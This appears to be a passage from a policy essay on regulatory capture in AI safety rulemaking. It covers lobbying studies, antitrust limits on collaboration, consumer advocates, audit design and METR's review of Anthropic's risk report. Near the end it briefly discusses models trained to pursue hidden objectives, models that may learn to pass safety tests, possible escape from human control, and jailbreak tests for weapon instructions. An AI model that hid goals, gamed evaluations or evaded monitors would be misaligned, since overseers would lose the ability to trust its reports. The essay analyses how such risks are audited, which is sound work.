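Wei and colleagues did their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and 10 named influence over academic research. Nine named control of information, seven named the media, and seven named officials' deference to technical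 experts and famous executives.

Only three of the experts discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One was the economist who thought training costs were already a large enough barrier. The other said developers weren't trying to protect their markets because they had not yet succeeded commercially, which was a stronger reason in early 2024 than it is now. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy.

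Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They drew on earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They then marked each instance of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 used to test the list and 75 more from Reuters. The articles date from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

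They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws, such as copyright and privacy laws. Companies most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint.

The 249 instances are reported behavior, not captured rules, and average about two and a half per article. If an executive argues that a rule would stifle innovation, a coder can record an attempt to shape the debate even if lawmakers ignore the argument or the argument is correct. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They also chose periods when governments were debating AI, so the articles they studied probably describe more lobbying than usual.

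Both studies are evidence of how companies try to influence rules, but neither measures how that influence changed a rule. They contain more about companies weakening rules than about companies using rules to shut out competitors, since complaints about red tape are usually arguments for fewer rules. But the studies can't rule out that companies also do the latter, because a company that wants to burden its rivals is unlikely to tell a reporter.

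### Why safety rules might be especially exposed

Dickinson argues that lawmaking for fast-moving technology is prone to capture by large technology companies. A badly designed restriction that protects these companies benefits each of them a lot, but its cost is spread so thinly over the public that few people have a reason to fight it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds a reason specific to safety rules, based on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked the bans because they removed legal competition. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. They sincerely want strict rules, and their support makes it politically easier for large developers to back rules that raise their rivals' costs.

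R Street also describes why an AI company might well want the government's protection from competition. Leadership in AI has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

The theory is a good reason to check who profits from a safety rule, but it is little help in judging whether the rule is justified, because most useful rules have sincere supporters and also help somebody's business. R Street's evidence shows that developers have a reason to seek protection, but not that they got it.

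R Street would rather have competing private bodies set the rules. It cites credit-rating agencies as companies that supply trustworthy information because their business depends on it, but a competitor of the large developers cites the same agencies as a warning.

### Cohere's objection

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defense ministries. He calls the large developers' plans a "cartel". The Canadian Press also reported his objection in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

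Gomez recalls that in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its own rules. It gave three agencies official status and never published criteria for other companies to earn it. After 25 years, there were still only three. The agencies went on to give their highest ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticizes, so he has his own reasons to want them kept out of rulemaking. But the history he describes suggests that official approval without published criteria can keep a market closed for decades.

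More competition might not have produced better ratings. The companies that sold the securities also paid for the ratings, so they could have used a wider choice of agencies to find the most generous one. A body that certifies AI models or testers should therefore publish its entry criteria, but it would also need to stop developers from choosing whoever is most lenient.

### Do large developers want the same rules?

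Large developers can reply that they have often fought strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which they would presumably have welcomed if they had mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund formed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The fund has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

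The developers also disagree with one another. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five companies:

| Company | Review before release | Outside audits or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with detailed safeguards for their independence |
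| OpenAI | The existing federal testing center does the testing; no position on blocking releases | Every state law should require independent audits |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly audits, at first mainly of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator licenses models and the data centers that train them | Testing as part of the license |
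| Meta | None; the government gets partly trained models and technical help during training | Not mentioned |

Wei and colleagues point out that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, so public statements are imperfect evidence. Still, if the five companies shared a plan to shut out rivals, we would expect them to agree more than they do. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month, while Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases.

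The rules could harm competition despite this disagreement. One well-placed company could obtain a provision that hurts small rivals if the other large companies don't care enough to object. A company can also profit from a law it opposes. Microsoft's licensing plan would probably be hard on newcomers whatever the company's motive, because a start-up would need a license before it could sell anything.

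Revenue thresholds are a stronger reply because they remove most of the direct cost for the smallest companies. But they don't stop customers from preferring a certified supplier, a problem that has already come up for open-weight models.

### Open-weight models

The federal testing framework that companies discussed at the White House in August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, some people think this will help open-weight developers catch up, because they will have fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear that customers will switch to closed models that the government has approved.

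A start-up that mainly wants a cheap model may not care about federal review, but a hospital might insist on it. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could volunteer a model for review. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were in the room when officials explained the framework, and officials had not clearly defined which models are "state-of-the-art". The companies in the room therefore gained an advantage unrelated to the cost of complying.

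A complete exemption for open-weight models would also be risky. A developer can withdraw a closed model if someone discovers a dangerous flaw, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The exemption also appears to leave out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

A fairer rule would set the same safety goal for open and closed models and let developers choose how to meet it. The developer of a closed model might monitor requests, while the developer of an open one might remove dangerous material from the training data. If an open model still gave serious help with a biological weapon, the rule should block its release. The developer would lose a product, but that loss would not be evidence of capture, because the rule exists to prevent such releases.

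Most large developers say they want open models to survive. In July 2026, Cohere and AI's biggest companies, except Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The letter is some evidence that the companies aren't working together to suppress open models, although signing it required little of them.

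### Should antitrust law allow cooperation on safety?

Gomez also accuses the large developers of asking to "bend competition rules". Agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under US antitrust law because competitors can use them to raise prices or exclude rivals. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that developers may avoid them for fear of an antitrust investigation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help developers work out how to cooperate on safety standards.

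The danger to competitors depends on what an antitrust exemption would cover. If one developer warns the others about a trick that gets around safeguards, no rival is worse off. An agreement to slow down is different, because cartels also work by restricting output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised. In September, Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that leading developers wanted industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development.

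A pause would not necessarily protect the leading developers. If it applied only to models more capable than today's best, smaller developers could use the time to catch up. If it stopped all AI development, it would preserve the current ranking.

An agreement on who is qualified is probably the most dangerous kind for small companies, because it can exclude them indefinitely. Gomez gives the example of European carmakers, who lobbied in 1985 for a broad exemption from competition law. They argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who could sell and repair them.

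The Justice Department already has a narrower tool than an exemption. Companies can describe a planned collaboration, and the department can reply in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it quickly issued several such letters to companies cooperating to supply protective equipment and medicine. An essay in ProMarket suggests that a letter could restrict AI developers to exchanging information about security risks and ensure that their shared best practices don't become a barrier to entry. Because the department could still sue later, a letter is less reassuring to developers than an exemption, but safer for everyone else.

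The US antitrust agencies opened a public inquiry into collaborations among competitors in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, responded that such collaborations can increase competition in AI. The center wants the agencies to ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A shared warning system would easily pass that test, but an agreement to slow development might not. If a slowdown is necessary for safety, it would be better for Congress to authorize it openly, with limits, than for companies to arrange it among themselves under a general exemption.

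### What data would show entrenchment

Governments could make this dispute much easier to settle by collecting a few figures, starting before a rule takes effect:

- **Compliance costs by company size.** If the cost barely rises with revenue, small companies carry a heavier burden.
- **Training runs just below a legal threshold.** An unusual number of models at slightly under 10^26 operations would suggest that developers are limiting their models to avoid California's rules.
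- **Customers' choices.** Researchers could record which models businesses use before and after certification begins, much as Johnson and colleagues recorded websites' vendors.
- **Waiting times and refusals.** A certifying body could publish how long it takes to approve each applicant, and whether its founding members get faster answers.

To show that safety rules shut out competitors, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar developers just below a regulatory threshold or in a country with different rules. A fall in the number of frontier developers would not be enough, because rising training costs could cause it without any regulation. There are too few frontier developers for precise statistics, but many thousands of businesses buy AI, so researchers would probably find the best evidence in customers' choices.

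To prove capture, researchers would need successive drafts of the rule and records of what each company asked for, as well as evidence of a clear effect on competition. For the federal testing framework, they could not establish even that effect, because the government has not published the framework's thresholds and outsiders can't tell which developers fall just above or below them.

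## Do seats, money and open records for other parties limit capture?

When only a few companies know what is in a safety framework, nobody else can object to it. Governments can bring other people in by giving an organised opponent a formal role, paying for participants who can't afford to attend, or publishing who took part. In US electricity regulation, opponents with legal rights and their own budgets have measurably changed regulators' decisions. There is less evidence that paying people to attend has this effect when they lack those rights, and open records mainly show who had access.

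### A third party with the regulator's rights

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for organised opposition in the paper *Tripartism* (1991) and the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that regulators and companies cooperate best when the same people deal with each other for years, because each side can reward good behaviour and punish bad. But long relationships also make capture and bribery easier. An agency can reduce this risk by rotating its inspectors or giving them less discretion, but it then loses much of the benefit of cooperation.

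They illustrate this with an example from the political scientist John Scholz. A company can cut pollution in good faith or do as little as it can get away with. The regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule strictly. The table shows the sulfur removed each year and what it costs the company.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
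| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the regulator and the company meet only once, each does better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons at $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. They can reach the better result if they meet repeatedly and the regulator turns strict whenever the company evades. Capture removes that threat, because a regulator that cares too much about the company's costs will stay flexible even when the company evades. The public then gets only 50 tons.

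Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public-interest group three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator has
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate
- to take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator

A company that wanted to evade would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. In Scholz's example, evading a flexible regulator saves $1 million a year. If winning over the regulator costs $300,000 in lobbying, evasion is profitable. If three groups could also sue, and each cost as much to win over, the total would be $1.2 million and the company would do better to cooperate.

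Ayres and Braithwaite don't want regulators to lose all sympathy for companies. A regulator that cares somewhat about a company's costs is less likely to insist on the letter of a rule when the company has found a better way to cut pollution. They call this "efficient capture", though it isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public gains from it.

The third party can be a business rather than a charity. They suggest that flour millers could challenge a cozy deal that keeps wheat expensive, and that car rental firms could press for better cars. For AI, an insurer or a hospital chain that buys models might be a good opponent, because it would bear some of the losses and could afford engineers. But it would have less reason to care about harm to people who aren't its customers.

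### What if the group is captured or extreme?

A company could also try to capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the group's leaders would risk losing their positions. If every member of every group can see what the regulator and the company agreed, rivals can accuse a leader who sold out and take the leader's place, or they can leave and start a new group. Similarly, a monopolist may keep its prices down if it fears that high prices would attract a competitor.

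The government might still choose a compliant group. There are two proposals for avoiding this. Political parties could state in their election platforms which groups they would give a role, or the government could give every citizen a voucher to pass on to a group of their choice.

Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about groups that are too aggressive. A campaign group may gain members by fighting a company publicly even when a quiet agreement would achieve more. They argue that excluding these groups makes this worse. A group with no real influence can offer its members only symbolic victories, and a group without information can't tell a cooperative company from an evasive one, so it attacks both. With information and a seat, it can show its members practical results. If it still sued without good reason, it would have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the company and the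 regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite's argument is plausible, but they had little evidence for it. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in US states where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that he measured involvement by complaints to the regulator, a far weaker form of involvement than a seat, and that poor enforcement might have caused the complaints. These are good reasons to discount his finding, but they don't show that a seat would have helped.

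They call their case "purely theoretical". *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their reforms probably wouldn't serve the general welfare. Braithwaite has since made the stronger claim, in *Responsive regulation*, that regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power" unless a third party takes part. The model doesn't prove this, because a regulator can resist a company's lobbying without help.

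The model is also about enforcing existing rules, and Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. A committee drafting AI rules might need separate groups to challenge industry on cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition, since few groups know enough about all three.

### Electricity customers with a paid advocate

The best test of organised opposition comes from US electricity pricing. In a rate review, a utility presents its costs to a state commission, which sets the prices for homes and businesses and the return the utility's shareholders may receive. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created a publicly funded advocate to represent customers in these reviews. The advocate receives everything the utility files, can call its own witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and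 a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for a $337 million increase in annual rates, based partly on a return of 11 percent. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method to argue for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, lower than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

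*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined all 1,349 major rate reviews of electric utilities from 1980 to 2007, controlling for interest rates, state politics and lasting differences between states. Commissions set returns 0.45 percentage points lower in states with a consumer advocate, a difference equal to $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent of the average utility's operating income. Utilities in those states were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year. The researchers suggest that utilities control their costs more carefully, or postpone asking for an increase, when they expect a challenge.

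This is much better evidence than participants' opinions, because it measures what regulators decided. But states didn't create advocates at random. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions had more effect than economic ones on whether a state created an advocate. A state that had turned against its utilities might have both created an advocate and cut their profits. Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each state with itself over time and by using another statistical technique designed for this problem. The comparison over time depends on the 16 states that created an advocate after 1980. For the seven that did so in 1981, the data cover only one earlier year.

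A lower return is also not always better for the public, because a utility that earns too little may neglect its power lines. Advocates were associated with lower prices for households relative to other customers, so households gained partly at the expense of businesses. Elected politicians appoint many of the advocates, who therefore have a reason to favor voters. The study shows that a funded opponent can move decisions away from what the industry wants, but it does not establish whether the new decisions were right.

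A party seated to oppose industry can fail to limit capture if it represents the wrong people. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). A company that buys AI models in bulk could similarly dominate customer representation on an AI committee and ask mainly for lower prices.

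Opponents can also be absent from the meetings where decisions are made. Katz and Schneider (2023) describe how the work of US utility advocates has spread from formal cases to working groups, task forces and legislative hearings. An advocate with strong rights in a formal proceeding may have none in an earlier workshop where officials and developers settle the important points.

US state insurance commissioners write model laws together through a national association, which appoints consumer representatives and pays the travel costs of some of them. These representatives have less power than the electricity advocates, since they can raise objections but can't compel an insurer to hand over its data. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, studied arrangements of this kind in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book and argued that they can help to prevent capture. His evidence comes from case studies,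 so it is better at showing how representatives can influence a rule than at measuring how much they do.

Wei and colleagues list public advocates and programs to empower consumers among the possible remedies for capture of AI policy, but did not test them. The electricity results are encouraging for AI because electricity officials, like AI officials, depend on a company's account of its own business. The results also fit the model of opposed experts, since the advocate and the utility want opposite things and can see the same documents. But tests for dangerous AI capabilities don't follow rules like those that let any trained accountant check a utility's accounts.

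### Paying for a seat

Taking part can strain a group's resources even when the seat is free. Environmental groups devoted half their available resources to a single EPA negotiation while it lasted, and standards committees can meet for years.

*Tripartism* gives an example from Australia in the early 1980s, when one of its authors worked at the national federation of consumer organisations. The federation could afford to send people to only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined some other invitations "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that it could join if it saw a problem. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but it works only if the committee expects the group to understand the drafts and to have someone available to send.

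The EU pays for this work more systematically. Under a 2012 regulation, it can fund organisations that represent consumers (ANEC), environmental interests (ECOS), workers and small businesses in European standardisation. Their experts can attend technical committees and propose changes, but they can't block a weak standard if they fail to persuade the national standards bodies, which cast the votes.

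Reviews of the EU system have mostly examined whether these groups can take part, which is easier to measure than whether their presence made products safer. A better evaluation would compare similar standards written with and without a funded expert, and count how many of the expert's proposals reached the final text. Without such an evaluation, the main argument for this funding is that people can't influence a meeting they can't attend, which is a good reason to pay for attendance but doesn't show that doing so prevents capture.

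An organisation that depends on a government grant may hesitate to embarrass the government, especially if the grant comes up for renewal every year. In California, since a 1988 ballot measure, people who represent consumers in insurance rate cases can instead recover reasonable fees if they made a substantial contribution to the decision. This rewards useful work and makes them less dependent on an official's goodwill. But they have to pay their experts first and might never get the money back, a risk that a small organisation could hardly take with a year of AI testing.

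### Balanced committees and open meetings

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency or the president sets up or uses an advisory committee that includes outsiders. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The government normally has to announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, and release the minutes and the papers that members received. A federal official must attend. Negotiated rulemaking committees generally work under the same law.

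An agency can still get company advice in private. It can meet companies one at a time and ask for their individual views, or have a subcommittee draft in private and report to the full committee. It can also close meetings that would reveal trade secrets or classified information, which might cover much of what a frontier developer has to say. The balance requirement is also hard to enforce, because some courts have found it too vague for judges to apply.

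A federal appeals court opened a wider gap in the law in 2005. Two organisations had sued over the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney led in 2001, arguing that industry executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Executives can therefore attend an official task force's meetings, and even help with its drafts, without making it subject to the law.

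The Super Intelligence Force could probably use the same gap when it negotiates with developers, as long as only officials make its decisions. But if the committee of about ten people that Trump promised includes outsiders and gives the government collective advice, the Act might require it to have balanced membership and open meetings, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

### What meeting logs reveal

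US rulemaking law doesn't generally require agencies to list everyone they talked to before publishing a proposal. Financial regulators chose to publish these contacts when they carried out the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used these records to study the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit.

She examined the meetings that five agencies logged before they proposed the rule in 2011, along with roughly 8,000 letters from the public, most of them copies of a form letter. Financial companies, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for more than three-quarters of the meetings. The logs showed that banks had far more chances than ordinary citizens to discuss details with the officials drafting the rule, although a count of letters alone would have suggested that citizens dominated the debate.

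The logs couldn't show what those meetings changed. Banks had more technical questions than anyone else, so we would expect them to meet regulators more often even if the regulators ignored every request. The final rule, issued in December 2013, was also stricter about hedging than the 2011 proposal. Between the two, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as a hedge, and that scandal may have influenced the rule more than the banks' many meetings did.

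Logs still help outsiders see where to look. If a log shows that a developer met officials in March about the definition of a safety incident, and the next draft narrows that definition, a journalist can ask why. An entry that lists the topic only as "AI policy" isn't much help. Companies may also move sensitive conversations to phone calls or to officials whose contacts nobody publishes, so a log should cover everyone who works on the rule.

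When the EU drafted its code of practice, other participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops. The US framework for testing frontier models has even less of a record. The administration could publish the names of the companies that attended its August meeting without revealing anything about how to build a weapon.

### Being heard and changing the rule

Opening the process to other parties may do little to change the text of a rule. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether comments affect final rules, using more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to make the changes business commenters wanted, but not those other commenters wanted. Business also had more influence on rules where it submitted a larger share of the comments.

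In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, which seems to suggest the opposite. Tran and colleagues add that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

The two findings are compatible. An agency can move a rule towards business on a few important points while citing many business comments only to explain why it disagrees. Agencies have a legal reason to answer comments they reject. In Levin's account (2025), the Supreme Court about a decade ago described responding to comments as a procedural duty under the main US rulemaking law. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organised interests sending enormous comments that seem designed for later lawsuits. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of influence,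 and a long, polite reply to an AI group doesn't show that its comment changed anything.

When a company or charity asks for a change to a rule and gets it, the agency may have been planning to make that change anyway. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split EPA rules from 2010 to 2022 into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions, and used AI to match comments to each one. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed. But it also revised 51.5 percent of the others, and most revisions were to obligations that no comment had addressed.

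The gap also shrank when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, and what remained could have been due to chance. Opposing comments were no more likely than supportive ones to be associated with a revision. Among the heavily discussed obligations, those with comments mainly from organisations had editorial changes more often than substantive ones. This last result is tentative because Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. They conclude that the main inequality comes earlier, in who has the resources to find and contest the important obligations.

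Detailed knowledge probably helps commenters more than submitting many comments. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. They also cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. More than half of requests for clearer language succeeded, but substantive requests succeeded much less often.

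These results suggest that it is better to spend public money on a few skilled opponents than to encourage thousands of people to send the same letter. They also suggest involving those opponents before officials publish a draft, while substantive changes are still easy to make.

### When the evidence is confidential

The funded advocate is the only one of these safeguards with good evidence that it changes regulatory outcomes. But it would be the hardest to set up for AI, because a developer's test results may contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm.

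An AI advocate would need a legal right to see unpublished test results and to question the people who ran the tests. It would also need staff with security clearances, a secure place to repeat important tests, and a judge who could hear its appeals in private. A typical utility advocate's budget would pay for only a few of the engineers AI companies compete to hire, so the office would need much more money, preferably committed for several years at a time. A levy on developers could provide the money if they had no say over the size of the levy or how it was spent.

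Secrecy creates another problem, which the utility advocates mostly don't face. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for a captured group depends on its members seeing what their leaders agreed to. If only two cleared staff can read the test results, the members can't tell whether those two gave in too easily. The government could clear people from at least two rival groups, let each group write its own opinion, and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. It should also stop cleared staff from going straight to a job at a developer.

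Funding seats on a standards committee would require less secrecy, because a committee can debate how to run a test without seeing any model's results. The people in those seats would still need practice, which they could get by trying draft tests on open-weight models.

Open records would be the easiest safeguard to adopt. Officials could publish the date of each contact with a developer, who attended and which provision they discussed. They could put dangerous details in a secret annex that a judge or a congressional committee could read, and publish each company's requests once the rule was final. Outsiders could then compare those requests with the drafts, as researchers partly managed to do with the European code, instead of relying on leaked papers.

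## Do independent auditors and conflict-of-interest rules limit capture?

Open records show which companies had officials' attention, but not whether those companies obey the resulting rules. Governments often rely on auditors to check this. The best evidence on auditors comes from India, where they became far more honest once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. The evidence is weaker or more mixed for conflict-of-interest rules, limits on officials taking industry jobs, and expiry dates for regulations.

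### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. Under safeguards set by the court that created the system, auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for filing a false report.

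*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

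1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to pay for real measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

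Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false reading of this kind. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behavior, rather than the new system attracting more honest people.

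About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest drop compared with the variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits would have achieved less if the regulator had ignored them.

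The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe, and with rechecks alone, auditors would still want to please the plant so that it hired them again. The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided auditing, and roughly 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year.

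### Which parts would work for AI?

Under the December accord, each of the six companies hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The easiest things to change would be how auditors are assigned and paid. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, choose one for each developer by lot, and pay them all from a levy on developers. If only three or four auditors qualified, a developer might try to stay friendly with all of them, but it could no longer fire one for an unfavorable report.

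Rechecking works well for pollution because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Some claims about AI can be rechecked in the same way. A second team could repeat a test of whether users can trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon, or whether a developer's monitoring software catches harmful commands. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model and its settings, since the version on sale might change within weeks.

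Rechecking individual tests would be better than rechecking whole audits. With six developers, rechecking a fifth of the audits would mean about one recheck a year. But if each test had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten results would face an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The most important claims about AI can't be checked by repeating a measurement. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. Two honest auditors could therefore agree and both be wrong. Paying auditors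 for accuracy might make this worse, because an auditor paid for matching a second opinion would have a reason to guess that opinion.

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and notice which investigators were too friendly to the companies. This would partly substitute for rechecks, but developers would have to allow publication.

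Another substitute is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind by the economist David Rahman. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could use the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. A public body could regularly set such tests for auditors, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that nobody has thought of.

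### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit-rating agencies now take fees from the companies that issue the bonds they rate. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors instead, while its rival Moody's was already charging issuers. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose to the same level, and the increase was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

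Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since the ratings investors paid for may have been too cautious. But two later studies that Duflo and colleagues cite also point to bias. In one, Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

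This evidence supports the concern behind the separated-funding proposal about evaluators who depend on developers' fees. The effect could be larger in AI, where an auditor would have few possible clients. AI also has no equivalent of the bond investor who would pay for a harsh opinion, except perhaps an insurer or a large customer.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews of an AI developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. According to its table of contents, the report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent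 much of the remaining harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could not inspect the models or monitoring systems themselves. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

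Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

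The review is good evidence that a voluntary reviewer can criticize its host. It also gives reason to worry about the coming years, because limited capability is the only source of safety that developers are working to remove.

Anthropic has since offered more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The arrangement covers six researchers, who have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

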